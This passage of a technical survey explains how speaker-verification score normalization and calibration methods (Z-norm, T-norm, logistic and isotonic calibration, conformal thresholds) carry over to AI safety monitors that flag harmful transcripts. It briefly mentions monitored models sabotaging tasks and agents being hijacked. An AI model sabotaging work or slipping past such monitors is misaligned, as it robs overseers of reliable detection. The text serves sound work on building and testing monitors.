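Genuine examples may also help less against a determined attacker. In *Target Dependent Score Normalization Techniques*, Fierrez-Aguilar, Ortega-Garcia and Gonzalez-Rodriguez tested several score normalization methods for signature verification. The best method, which relied on each person's genuine signatures, improved performance by 53% against random forgeries but by only 19% against skilled ones.

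### Why an ideal score would not need normalization

Many researchers regard normalization as a stopgap. Swart and Brümmer (2017), in *A Generative Model for Score Normalization in Speaker Recognition*, proved that it is unnecessary under ideal conditions. Suppose the system's model exactly matches the statistical process that produced all the recordings, and its score s is the true log likelihood ratio under that process. By Bayes' rule, this score and the prior odds are then enough to calculate the probability that the caller is genuine. Scores against a cohort of other people's recordings add nothing, because they could only help estimate how voices and phone lines behave, which the model already describes exactly.

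Swart and Brümmer list four ways these conditions can fail. The exact calculation may be too complex, so the system approximates it. The statistical model may fit the data badly. There may be too little training data to estimate the model's parameters. The recordings may come from new languages or phone networks. In each case, the cohort scores contain information about how the system behaves under current conditions, and a good method should use it.

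NIST's evaluations fit this account. According to Matějka and colleagues, the best systems in 2010 and 2012 did not use normalization. Those evaluations used only English calls over the same kinds of phone line as in earlier years, and plenty of matching training data was available. The 2016 evaluation introduced new languages and new kinds of phone line, and normalization was key to the best results.

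Swart and Brümmer also built a method from their theory. It treats each score as an average plus an effect of the voiceprint, an effect of the recording and random noise, and estimates the two effects from the cohort scores. On recordings of 300 people reading set phrases, it did about as well as ZT-norm or better, even though it could only shift scores, not rescale them.

Normalization can make a monitor's scores less comparable if they are already correct log likelihood ratios. For model A, the log likelihood ratios of harmless cases have a mean of −3.125 and a standard deviation of 2.5, while for model D the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 1. Z-norm would turn both into a standard normal distribution. The same normalized score would then be stronger evidence of harm for A than for D, although equal scores meant the same thing for both models before. An operator who wants likelihood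 ratios should therefore normalize the scores before converting them.

### From voices to AI models

These methods may also work for AI monitors because the two problems have a similar structure, but experiments on voices cannot confirm this. The parts of the two problems correspond as follows.

| Speaker verification | AI monitoring |
|---|---|
| Enrolled speaker | Monitored model |
| Test recording | Transcript of what the model read or did |
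| Impostor recordings | Harmless transcripts |
| Genuine recordings | Harmful transcripts |
| Updated voiceprint | New model version |

It may seem odd that genuine speakers correspond to harmful transcripts, but both are what the system is trying to detect.

Z-norm is the easiest method to carry over to safety monitors. The operator gives every monitored model the same harmless tasks, scores the transcripts, and computes a mean and standard deviation for each model. The monitor then subtracts that model's mean from each new score and divides the result by that model's standard deviation. This requires no access to the monitored model's internals, so it works for guard models as well as probes. The best support for Z-norm is Shire and Kim's finding that updates changed false-positive rates mostly by changing the mean and spread of the scores, which Z-norm corrects.

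A safety monitor's cohort should probably also resemble the transcripts being scored. Tehabsim and colleagues set a threshold on curated instructions and then applied it to real users' prompts, which resembles normalizing Cantonese calls with an English cohort. An operator could follow Matějka and colleagues by collecting harmless transcripts from many tasks and comparing each new transcript with the most similar ones, such as those of the same length and subject.

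T-norm is harder to transfer. The equivalent would be to run the same prompt through other monitored models and subtract their average score. This could reduce false alarms from harmless prompts that sound dangerous, because they would score high with every model. But a harmful prompt would also score high with every model, so T-norm would subtract the signal the monitor is meant to detect. This can't happen in speaker verification, because a recording belongs to one person and is an impostor recording for everybody else. T-norm makes more sense when the harm comes from what one model does, such as sabotaging a task that other models complete honestly. Even then, it fails if the other models misbehave in the same way.

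An engineer can be sure that two recordings come from different people, but whether a transcript is harmless is often a matter of judgment, and unlabelled traffic contains some harm. If 5% of the supposedly harmless transcripts from model A were harmful, their mean score would be 0.125 and their standard deviation 1.14. A normalized threshold of 2.326 would then correspond to a raw score of 2.77, and the monitor would catch 39% of harmful cases instead of 57%. Matějka and colleagues removed cohort scores more than four or five standard deviations from the mean, but that would not help here because A's harmful cases average only 2.5 standard deviations above the harmless ones.

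Speaker recognition systems can draw on hundreds or thousands of voices, but an operator may have only a handful of AI models. This hardly matters for Z-norm, because each model can produce as many harmless transcripts as the operator is willing to pay for. But it seriously limits any method that uses other models as the cohort. Several versions of one model family resemble a group of people who enrolled from the same meeting, so normalizing with them could repeat the failure that Heo and colleagues found. Having few models also makes it hard to learn how much the mean and spread usually vary from model to model, which an operator would need to know before borrowing an average standard deviation from the other models.

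The voiceprints that Mirghafori and Heck studied changed a little with each recording, so they could give the old mean a weight of 90%. A new AI model replaces the old one all at once. If model B replaced model A and the operator fully updated the standard deviation but moved the mean only 10% of the way to its new value, the false-positive rate would be 2.6% instead of 1%. The operator should therefore discard the old mean and standard deviation and measure both again on the new model before putting it into use.

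## Turning scores into likelihood ratios and probabilities

A normalized score shows how unusual a case is among a model's harmless cases. The strength of the evidence of harm also depends on how common that score is among the model's harmful cases, which normalization doesn't account for. The same normalized score can therefore be stronger evidence of harm from model A than from model D. *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification* (Li and Lee, 2026) makes the same point about voices, that normalization can make scores more comparable without making them correct likelihood ratios. For this reason, speaker recognition engineers often also calibrate scores, which here means mapping each score to a likelihood ratio.

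### From a likelihood ratio to an alarm

Suppose that a share π of all cases is harmful, that missing a harmful case costs C_miss, and that a false alarm costs C_fa. For a case with score s, raising an alarm has an expected cost of C_fa × P(harmless | s), and staying silent has an expected cost of C_miss × P(harmful | s). The alarm is the cheaper choice when

C_miss × P(harmful | s) ≥ C_fa × P(harmless | s)

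Bayes' rule turns this into a condition on the likelihood ratio, and taking logarithms gives the form that engineers use:

log [ p(s | harmful) / p(s | harmless) ] ≥ log (C_fa / C_miss) + log [ (1 − π) / π ]

In *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?*, Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021) divide this rule between the system and the user. The system supplies the left-hand side, and the user supplies the right-hand side because the base rate and the costs depend on where the system is used.

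If an operator considers a missed case 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and one case in 1,000 is harmful, the monitor should raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio is at least 999 / 100, or about 10. For model C, where one case in 100 is harmful, a likelihood ratio of about 1 is enough.

| | Log likelihood ratio of score s | Threshold for s | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.5s − 3.125 | 2.17 | 1.5% | 63% |
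| Model B | 2.08s − 4.17 | 3.10 | 1.5% | 63% |
| Model C (higher base rate) | 2.5s − 3.125 | 1.25 | 10.6% | 90% |
| Model D (less accurate monitor) | s − 0.5 | 2.80 | 0.25% | 3.6% |

The four thresholds differ, but each is the score at which the probability of harm reaches about 1%. An operator with correct probabilities could use one probability threshold for all four models, as long as the consequences of each kind of error are the same across models.

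The rule leaves model D almost unmonitored, which is the right decision for the assumed losses. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the average loss per case is 0.100 without a monitor. The monitor lowers this to 0.052 on model A but only to 0.099 on model D. An operator who finds D's 3.6% detection rate unacceptable either needs a better monitor for D or has underestimated the loss from a missed case.

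Brümmer and colleagues object to the common alternative of fixing the false-positive rate. They argue that the base rate and how bad each kind of error is still determine which decisions are good, even if the user never states them. For example, a 1% false-positive rate on both A and D is optimal only if a missed case is 68 times as bad as a false alarm on A and 161 times as bad on D, and few operators would choose those numbers deliberately. But the objection is weaker when nobody knows the base rate or has enough harmful cases to estimate a likelihood ratio, which is the usual situation in AI monitoring.

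### Logistic regression: a scale and an offset

The standard method in speaker recognition multiplies each score by a scale a and adds an offset b:

ℓ = a × s + b

Logistic regression finds the values of a and b that make ℓ behave as much like a log likelihood ratio as possible. It needs labelled examples, H of them harmful and N harmless, and it minimizes

(π / H) × Σ log(1 + e^−(ℓ + τ)) over harmful cases + ((1 − π) / N) × Σ log(1 + e^(ℓ + τ)) over harmless cases

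where τ = log [π / (1 − π)]. The first sum penalizes low values of ℓ for harmful cases, and the second penalizes high values for harmless ones. The engineer chooses π, so the mix of harmful and harmless examples in the training data doesn't matter. The same method has the name Platt scaling when its output is a probability.

A straight line is exactly right for the models in the table, because each has normally distributed harmful and harmless scores with the same standard deviation. Real scores seldom meet this condition. Brümmer and Doddington (2013), in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, found that no single line fitted their speaker recognition scores everywhere, so they had to choose where it should fit best. They trained the line on about 120 million scores and tested it on about 80 million, using NIST's cost measure for decisions at likelihood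 ratios of about 99 and 1,000. Training objectives that put more weight on high thresholds beat ordinary logistic regression there, but fitted worse at lower thresholds.

A monitor for rare harm also works at high thresholds, so an operator might want to copy this. Brümmer and Doddington warn that the advantage may disappear with a small calibration set, and an operator has the fewest harmless examples to learn from at high thresholds.

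### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression drops the straight-line assumption and requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability of harm. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, sorts the examples by score and gives each harmful case a 1 and each harmless case a 0. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, repeating until no value is out of order.

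Suppose six examples, ordered from lowest score to highest, are harmless, harmless, harmful, harmless, harmful and harmful. Only the third and fourth are out of order, so averaging those two gives probabilities of harm of 0, 0, ½, ½, 1 and 1. Half of the examples are harmful, so the likelihood ratio equals the odds of harm, which are 1 for the middle two scores and infinite for the top two.

Two cases are too few to justify an infinite likelihood ratio, so the method needs plenty of data. With millions of scores, the problem mostly goes away. Brümmer and Doddington got about the same loss from an isotonic map as from their best straight line. Isotonic regression also gives different scores the same value, as it did with the third and fourth examples, and these ties limit where an operator can put a threshold.

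### Measuring calibration error

Brümmer and du Preez (2006), in *Application-Independent Evaluation of Speaker Detection*, proposed a cost for log likelihood ratios that does not depend on one choice of base rate and costs. It has since become known as Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [ average of log₂(1 + e^−ℓ) over harmful cases + average of log₂(1 + e^ℓ) over harmless cases ]

A monitor that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1, and so provides no information, has a Cllr of 1. Confident mistakes raise Cllr sharply. A reported likelihood ratio of 14.7 adds 0.09 to the sum in the first average if the case is harmful, but 3.97 to the sum in the second if it is harmless. Brümmer and du Preez interpret Cllr as an expected cost over a range of possible uses and split it into a part due to poor discrimination and a part due to poor calibration.

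To separate the two parts, an engineer recalibrates the scores using the test set's correct labels, usually by isotonic regression, and computes Cllr again. This gives the minimum Cllr, the lowest value that any adjustment of the scores could achieve without changing their order. The difference between the original Cllr and this minimum is the calibration error. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) reports this difference as a percentage of the total. It also uses a version of Cllr weighted for a base rate of 1%, which is closer to the conditions of a safety monitor than the equal weights in the formula above.

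The detection cost does the same for one particular use:

detection cost = [ C_miss × π × (1 − TPR) + C_fa × (1 − π) × FPR ] / min[ C_miss × π, C_fa × (1 − π) ]

Dividing by the smaller of the two products sets the cost of the better trivial policy, either always raising an alarm or never raising one, to 1. The actual cost uses the threshold from Bayes' rule, while the minimum cost uses the threshold that gives the lowest cost on the test data. The gap between the two costs measures calibration error at that operating point.

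Suppose the operator calibrates the monitor on model A and applies the same map to models B and D. The base rate is one in 1,000, and the operator again counts a missed case as 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Model, with A's calibration | FPR | TPR | Actual cost | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.5% | 63% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Model B | 8.2% | 87% | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Model D | 1.5% | 12% | 1.03 | 0.99 |

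On B, the monitor could remove nearly half of the cost but removes only 5%, and calibration error accounts for almost all of the loss. On D, using A's calibration is slightly worse than having no monitor. The gap for D is small only because there was so little to gain, so an operator needs to look at both columns to judge whether a small gap is reassuring.

Brümmer and colleagues found a real case as extreme as model B. On very clean recordings, a standard speaker verifier separated speakers almost perfectly, with an equal error rate of about 0.1%. Yet at some base rates, its decisions were much worse than ignoring the voice and always giving the more likely answer. Its calibration had come from other kinds of recordings. The verifier in *A Speaker Verification Backend* was trained on more varied data and was much better calibrated on all three test sets.

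### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the usual method for neural networks, is logistic calibration without the offset. It converts a probability to log odds, divides by a fitted number T, and converts back. For example, a probability of 0.9 has log odds of 2.2. Dividing by T = 2 gives 1.1, which converts back to a probability of 0.75.

A single temperature can leave scores poorly calibrated when the input format changes. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model on 1,000 safety cases, each presented in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and the record of an agent's actions. They tested it on three benchmarks with unfamiliar record formats or safety policies. Without calibration, the guard's expected calibration error averaged about 30 percentage points. A temperature fitted on the familiar formats lowered this to 18.5 points.

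Pham and colleagues did better by changing the training. They penalized the guard when its confidence in one version of a case exceeded the probability it assigned to the right answer in the other versions, with a smaller penalty for too little confidence. The average error fell to 7.9 points, and F1 scores stayed about the same. The experiment varied the format and the policy, so it did not test whether the training also helps with text from different monitored models.

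### Correcting for a changed base rate

If only the base rate changes, the likelihood ratios remain correct and the probabilities are easy to repair:

new odds of harm = old odds of harm × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Here π is the old base rate and π′ is the new one. A score of 2.326 from model A corresponds to a 1.5% probability of harm. Model C's base rate of harm is ten times as high, so the correction multiplies the odds by 10.1 and gives the correct probability, 13%.

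The operator may not know the new base rate. Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker showed in 2002 how to estimate it from unlabelled cases. Their method takes the old base rate as its first estimate and uses it to correct the probability of every new case. It then averages these probabilities to get the next estimate, and repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing.

The method assumes that harmful and harmless cases each keep the same score distribution as before. A new monitored model can easily break this assumption. Suppose an operator applies A's calibration to model B and uses the method to estimate B's base rate. B's harmless cases score higher than A's, but the method can adjust only the base rate to fit those scores, so it estimates about 15% when the true rate is 0.1%. A score of 2.326 then converts to a 72% probability of harm instead of 0.2%. The correction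 is safe only if the operator has separate evidence that neither distribution has changed.

### Recording conditions as inputs

A single scale and offset cannot suit both a clear phone line and a noisy room, so speaker recognition researchers have tried making the calibration depend on the recording. *Investigation of Different Calibration Methods for Deep Speaker Embedding based Verification Systems* (Lavrentyeva, Novoselov et al., 2022) compares ordinary logistic regression with two neural networks. One of them, MagNetO, computes a scaling factor for each recording. The other, SONet, which the paper introduces, uses both recordings in a comparison to predict a scale and an offset for that pair.

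They tuned every system on NIST's 2018 development data and tested it on one matching dataset and three others. The table gives the minimum detection cost and then the actual detection cost.

| Calibration | Matching calls | Other languages | Other recording channel | Other language and channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.162 / 0.185 | 0.408 / 0.577 | 0.219 / 0.540 | 0.604 / 0.975 |
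| Logistic regression with adaptive S-norm | 0.169 / 0.195 | 0.256 / 0.257 | 0.229 / 0.245 | 0.609 / 0.737 |
| MagNetO | 0.160 / 0.165 | 0.447 / 2.418 | 0.210 / 0.242 | 0.631 / 0.723 |
| SONet | 0.165 / 0.168 | 0.399 / 2.042 | 0.196 / 0.261 | 0.609 / 0.746 |

All four methods worked on matching calls. When only the recording channel changed, both networks removed most of the calibration error that logistic regression left. But on calls in other languages, the networks' loss was more than twice that of rejecting every caller. Lavrentyeva and colleagues suggest that without further constraints, the networks partly learn to recognize speakers instead of correcting for conditions.

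Adding score normalization to plain logistic regression gave the steadiest results. In the other languages, it removed nearly all of the gap between actual and minimum cost and also lowered the minimum. Much calibration error remained when both the language and the channel differed. The networks became similarly stable only after the researchers added normalization and a penalty that limited how much the scale and offset varied within one kind of recording.

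Li and Lee use a simpler design that can fail in fewer ways. Their logistic regression combines the normalized score with a few quality measures, such as the length of each recording and its average score against impostors. They adjust every measure except length for the system's uncertainty about each voice. On the hardest of three standard tests, one of their systems had an equal error rate of 1.62% with conventional normalization, 1.49% with conventional quality measures added, and 1.39% with the full uncertainty-aware method.

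These gains are in discrimination. Li and Lee report equal error rates and minimum detection costs, which both use the best threshold found after the fact. They don't report the actual detection cost, which would have shown whether a threshold fixed in advance worked as well.

### A calibrator that seemed to transfer and one that did not

Two AI studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether calibration carries over to new data. The more encouraging one, *BELIEFRAG* (Pu, 2026), describes a system that answers questions by searching documents. After each search, its controller estimates the probability that the language model could now answer correctly. The estimate comes from a logistic regression on seven measurements, such as how well the documents support an answer and how much information is missing.

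Pu fitted this calibrator on 300 questions from one dataset, HotpotQA, chose its configuration on another 156, and then froze it. Across six question-answering datasets, the median raw score varied by 0.352 and the median calibrated score by only 0.048, so a threshold of 0.50 fell at a similar place in each dataset's distribution of calibrated scores.

Part of this improvement comes from the narrower range of the calibrated scores. The measurements run from 0 to 1, but with the weights Pu reports, the calibrated score can only fall between about 0.41 and 0.79. If the raw scores used the whole range, squeezing them into that interval would by itself cut the spread from 0.352 to about 0.13. The rest may be real alignment, but similar medians don't prove that the probabilities are right. If one dataset's questions are easier, its correct probabilities should be higher.

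The less encouraging study, *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026), tested seven models that read images and text. Each model classified inputs as safe or unsafe, and the score was the probability it gave to the answer "unsafe". The scores depended heavily on the wording of the request. Across 15 wordings with the same meaning, the score for one input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark.

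Weng and colleagues built two calibrated scorers for each model from 8,109 labelled images in UnsafeBench. One used the best single wording and the other the average of all 15. They set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate, then applied the scorers and thresholds unchanged to new images from UnsafeBench and to a second benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench.

| Average over seven models | FPR, UnsafeBench | FPR, HoliSafe-Bench | Calibration error, UnsafeBench | Calibration error, HoliSafe-Bench |
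|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single wording, calibrated | 5.1% | 19.5% | 4.2 points | 13.3 points |
| Average of 15 wordings, calibrated | 6.0% | 17.4% | 4.9 points | 9.7 points |

Results varied widely between models around these averages. With the average of 15 wordings, the false-positive rate on HoliSafe-Bench was 2.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 27.0% for Qwen3-VL-30B. The task changed between the benchmarks, from judging an image alone in UnsafeBench to judging an image together with a question in HoliSafe-Bench. A change in base rate can't be the reason, because it doesn't affect a false-positive rate, and the two benchmarks have similar shares of unsafe inputs anyway (38% and 43%).

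Calibration could not have prevented this, because a map that always gives a higher output for a higher score keeps the cases in the same order. A threshold on the calibrated scores therefore flags the same inputs as the matching threshold on the raw scores. Weng and colleagues checked this for the 15-wording average and found no changed decisions in 127,428 comparisons. Isotonic regression did change some decisions, because it can give different scores the same output. For Llama-3.2-11B, the threshold meant to give a 5% rate could reach only 2.5% on the training data, and the rate fell to 0.6% on HoliSafe-Bench.

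Pu's calibrator weighs several measurements instead of one, so it can give different calibrated scores to two datasets with the same raw score, which no map of a single score can do. Pu's six datasets were also more similar to each other, and the calibrator did worse when the evidence came from web snippets instead of Wikipedia. Its AUROC fell from 0.775 to 0.651, and changing the threshold could not restore the lost ranking accuracy.

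The two studies also measure different parts of the distribution. Pu compares medians, and the threshold of 0.50 lies near the middle, since 68% of the scores in the main experiment passed it. Weng and colleagues look at the top 5% of safe inputs, where a modest shift can triple the number of false alarms. A safety monitor operates in that upper tail, so their result is the better guide to what an operator should expect.

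Neither study tests what happens when one monitor scores several AI models. Weng and colleagues compare seven classifiers, each with its own calibration. Pu tried a second language model in the question-answering system but fitted a new calibrator for it.

### Too few harmful cases

Every method that produces likelihood ratios needs examples of harm. The equivalent examples in speaker recognition are scores from genuine speakers, which are plentiful. The calibration set in *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition* (2014) contained about 42 million scores, of which about 29,000 (0.07%) came from genuine speakers. By contrast, Gao's test of a probe on hijacked agents had 38 harmful cases, and an operator with a newly released model may have none.

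How much this matters depends on how well the monitor works. Suppose the operator has ten harmful cases from model A and knows that the scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The mean harmful score then has a standard error of 0.32. An error of that size in either direction moves the threshold for a likelihood ratio of 10 only slightly, and the false-positive rate stays between 1.3% and 1.6%. For model D, where the monitor is weaker, the same error can put the false-positive rate anywhere from 0.01% to 0.8%. Under these assumptions, ten cases are enough for a good monitor but far too few for a weak one.

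More examples don't help if they don't resemble real cases. Operators mostly have to stage harmful cases, by writing attacks or instructing a model to misbehave, and staged cases may be more blatant than real ones. If real harmful cases from model A had a mean score of 1.5 instead of 2.5, a score of 3.5 would have a likelihood ratio of 62, but the calibrated monitor would report 277, and the calibration data would not reveal the error.

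A compromise is to normalize each model's scores on its own harmless cases, then fit one scale and offset to the pooled harmful cases from all models. This resembles the combination that worked best for Lavrentyeva and colleagues, and it needs few harmful cases from any one model. It is exactly right for models A and B. For model D it would overstate the evidence, because using the same scale and offset for every model assumes that the monitor detects harm equally well in all of them.

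The operator can test that assumption with a few harmful cases from each model, far fewer than fitting a separate map would take. After normalization, harmful cases have a mean of 2.5 for model A and 1 for model D. With ten cases from D, the difference is almost five standard errors, so the operator would see that D needs its own calibration or a better monitor.

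## Tying scores to a false-alarm rate

An operator with no harmful cases from a new model can usually still collect harmless ones, which are enough to give each score a fixed meaning. The method replaces each raw score with the share of that model's harmless cases that score at least as high. A raw score of 2.326 becomes 1% for model A but 6.4% for model B, and a raw score of 3.29 becomes 1% for model B. If the monitor raises an alarm at 1% or less, both models have a false-positive rate of 1%.

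Z-norm gives the same result for A and B, but in general it matches only the mean and spread of the harmless scores. Replacing scores with shares matches the whole distribution. The drawback is that the false-positive rate at a strict threshold depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores, whereas a mean uses every harmless case.

### One scale for every release

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure for releasing security software. Berlin works for Cisco, which sells such software, and a Cisco blog post presents the method to customers. These customers write rules such as "block every request that scores above 0.8", but a retrained detector gives different scores, so a rule that used to block 1 in 1,000 harmless requests may start to block 1 in 200.

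For each release, the developer runs the new detector on n harmless cases and sorts their scores. The kth-highest score then needs an estimated false-positive rate. The obvious estimate, k/n, is slightly too high. The n scores leave n + 1 gaps for a new harmless score to fall into, all equally likely, so on average the true rate is k/(n + 1). Berlin uses a similar formula that gives the median instead of the mean:

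estimated FPR = (k − 0.3175) / (n + 0.365)

For the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, the three estimates are 1%, 0.999% and 0.968%. The choice matters little, because the random error from having so few cases in the tail is much larger than the differences between the estimates.

Straight lines connect these points into a curve. There is no data beyond the highest harmless score, so Berlin extends the line through the last two points. With 1,000 harmless cases, the curve's last point is at a false-positive rate of about 0.07%, so any threshold for 0.01% is a guess based on only two cases. Berlin recommends collecting more harmless cases rather than relying on the extension.

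The last step converts false-positive rates to a fixed scale.

| Calibrated score | Share of harmless cases at or above it |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% |
| 0.85 | 0.001% |
| 0.95 | 0.0001% |

Between two rows, the calibrated score changes in proportion to the logarithm of the false-positive rate, so a rate of 0.3% becomes about 0.40. A linear scale would squeeze all the strict thresholds into a tiny interval. A calibrated score is not the probability that a case is harmful. For example, if 1 in 1,000 of model A's cases is harmful, a case that scores exactly 0.5 has a 9% chance of being harmful.

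The developer ships the curve with the detector, so customers can keep the same rules from one release to the next. Berlin's method resets all thresholds at once, whereas Shire and Kim reset one threshold after each update. The code is open source, and a Python package, *FPRCal*, has been available since July 2026.

According to Cisco, the common scale also makes different detectors comparable, such as one for malicious prompts and one for leaks of private data. A rule that combines detectors still needs its false-alarm rate measured separately. If two detectors each flag 0.1% of harmless requests, blocking every request that either one flags could block between 0.1% and 0.2% of harmless requests, depending on how often both flag the same ones.

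Berlin tested the method on a public collection of credit card transactions, using 59,706 legitimate ones to fit the curve and another 139,315 to check it.

| Calibrated score | Target FPR | FPR on new transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 10.053% |
| 0.30 | 1% | 1.023% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.1005% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.0093% |

The relative error was at most 2.3% for targets down to 0.1%, and 7.2% for the 0.01% target. The 7.2% figure was partly luck, because only about six of the transactions used for fitting scored above the threshold for that target, so an error of 40% would not have been surprising. The check produced only 13 false alarms at that threshold, so the true rate could be anywhere between 0.005% and 0.016%.

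The test used one fraud detector and one random split of the data. It confirms that the curve holds for new cases from the same population. The method is meant for comparing releases, but Berlin did not retrain the detector and compare two. The best evidence for that use comes from Shire and Kim, whose new thresholds worked well after real model updates, though only for a target of 1%.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

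Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score among 1,000 harmless examples, hoping for a false-positive rate of 1%. The true rate depends on which examples were sampled, and in 95% of samples it lies between about 0.5% and 1.7%. This interval is the same for every monitor whose scores have no ties, however accurate the monitor is. If the thresholds for two models are set this way, their true false-positive rates can easily differ by a factor of two by chance alone.

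Berlin gives a rule for planning the sample. To estimate a false-positive rate p to within a relative error r, with 95% confidence, the number of harmless cases should be about

n = 4 / (r² × p)

| Target FPR | Cases for an error of at most 50% | Cases for an error of at most 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 4,000,000 |

A test with no false alarms can also be weak evidence that a monitor's false-positive rate is low. A monitor with a true rate of 10% would still raise no alarms on 23 harmless cases 9% of the time (0.9²³), so that result does not exclude a 10% rate at 95% confidence. Excluding 10% takes 29 harmless cases with no false alarms, excluding 5% takes 59, and excluding 1% takes 299.

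Gao ran into this limit with a probe for a web-browsing agent. Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, too few for a false-alarm budget of either 5% or 10%. The protocol therefore set no threshold, and Gao reports this as an abstention rather than a false-positive rate of zero.

Harmless cases count for less when they come in groups, such as many transcripts of the same task. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, proved how much less in large samples. If n cases come in groups of m, they determine a threshold about as precisely as

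n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent cases, where ρ is the correlation between members of a group in whether they fall above or below the threshold. With 1,000 transcripts from 50 tasks, 20 per task, and a correlation of 0.1, the operator effectively has 345 cases. The answer also depends on the threshold. In one collection of documents, about 1,000 rows were worth 217 independent ones for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

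### Guarantees from ranks

Conformal prediction turns the share of harmless cases into a guarantee. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to language models that screen email for phishing and spam. For each new email, they compute

p = (1 + number of harmless cases that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

and raise an alarm if p is at most the target rate, for example 1%. The guarantee requires the new harmless case and the n stored ones to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to rank first, second or last among all n + 1, so it falls in the top 1% at most 1% of the time. The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the scores or the quality of the monitor.

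This guarantee is an average over all the sets of harmless cases that the operator might have collected. From one set of about 1,000 to another, the true rate still varies between 0.5% and 1.7%. A stricter guarantee limits how often the true rate exceeds the target. With 1,000 harmless cases, raising the threshold from the tenth-highest score to just above the fifth-highest keeps the true rate below 1% with more than 95% confidence. At this higher threshold, only 0.5% of harmless cases would raise an alarm on average, but on model A the monitor would catch about 47% of harmful cases instead of 57%.

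Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested both kinds of guarantee on monitors that read a reply as the model writes it. Their monitor scores every step and raises an alarm the first time a score crosses a single fixed threshold. They count a whole reply as one case, however many steps it has. For the average guarantee, they pick the threshold that raises the most alarms while satisfying

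[n / (n + 1)] × share of safe replies flagged + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ target

The second term treats the next reply as if it were already a false alarm, which corrects for the limited sample.

Schirmer and colleagues tested both methods on math solutions written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, where "unsafe" meant a wrong answer, and on two collections of harmful and harmless conversations. Both kept false alarms within their targets in every test. Detection depended on the underlying score, and was close to 100% with a classifier trained on similar data but below 80% when Llama Guard scored conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. The method assumes that calibration cases come from the same distribution as deployment cases, and the researchers did not test whether a threshold set using Claude's solutions would work on Mistral's.

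Coarse scores limit all of these methods. In the email tests, Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10, while a small fine-tuned classifier gave 1,176. For a 1% target, an ordinary threshold on Claude's scores flagged 4.0% of harmless emails, probably because the threshold fell on a score that many harmless emails shared, so the monitor flagged all of them. The conformal rule moved to the next score up, which reduced the false-positive rate to 0.8% but also lowered detection from 93.8% to 87.5%.

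With GPT-4o's scores, the conformal rule caught only 56.4% of unwanted emails, because the nearest score that met the target had a false-positive rate of 0.1%. When Bista and colleagues averaged three randomized runs of GPT-4o, they got 105 different scores, and detection rose to 73.2% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. An operator whose guard model produces round-number scores may therefore need finer scores to get close to the intended rate.

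### Why a new model breaks the guarantee

Harmless cases from an old model and a new one are generally not exchangeable. If an operator ranks model B's harmless cases against scores stored from model A, 6.4% of those cases fall in the top 1%. When the two groups differ, the false-positive rate can exceed its target by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. For A and B this distance is 19 percentage points, so with a 1% target the rate is guaranteed only not to exceed 20%.

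Much smaller changes can also break the guarantee. When Bista and colleagues set the small classifier's threshold on legitimate emails from one public collection and tested it on another, the false-positive rate was 2.1% instead of 1%.

In principle, an operator can repair the guarantee by giving more weight to the old cases that most resemble the new ones. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) found that this failed without warning for three of four safety classifiers. The weights came from a model trained to tell old inputs from new ones by their embeddings. It separated them perfectly, so every old case received the same minimum weight and the weighting had no effect. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers helped in the one kind of shift Leong tested it on.

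An easier option for an operator with a new AI model is to set the threshold again on that model's own harmless cases. Bista and colleagues recommend doing the same after any change to the scoring model or its prompt.

### A guarantee for normalized scores

Score normalization alone provides no such guarantee, but *Identities, Not Pairs* (Khazem, 2026) shows how to add one. The paper covers systems that decide whether two images show the same thing, such as a product, car or landmark. It did not test faces. People usually set the threshold for these systems by comparing all pairs of images of different things. A thousand images give 499,500 pairs, which looks like a huge sample.

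The pairs are far from independent because every image appears in 999 of them. An image that resembles many others, like the wolves in speaker recognition, raises hundreds of scores at once. In Khazem's tests, a threshold set from the pairs produced false matches at up to 2.87 times the intended rate. A method that treated the pairs as independent was meant to stay within its target with 95% confidence, but it exceeded the target in up to 55% of repetitions.

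Khazem's method, COVE, adds the two new images to the m stored ones and ranks the new pair's score among all (m + 2)(m + 1)/2 pairs. If the new images show different things and all the images are exchangeable, the new pair is equally likely to have any rank, so the average rate of false matches can't exceed the target.

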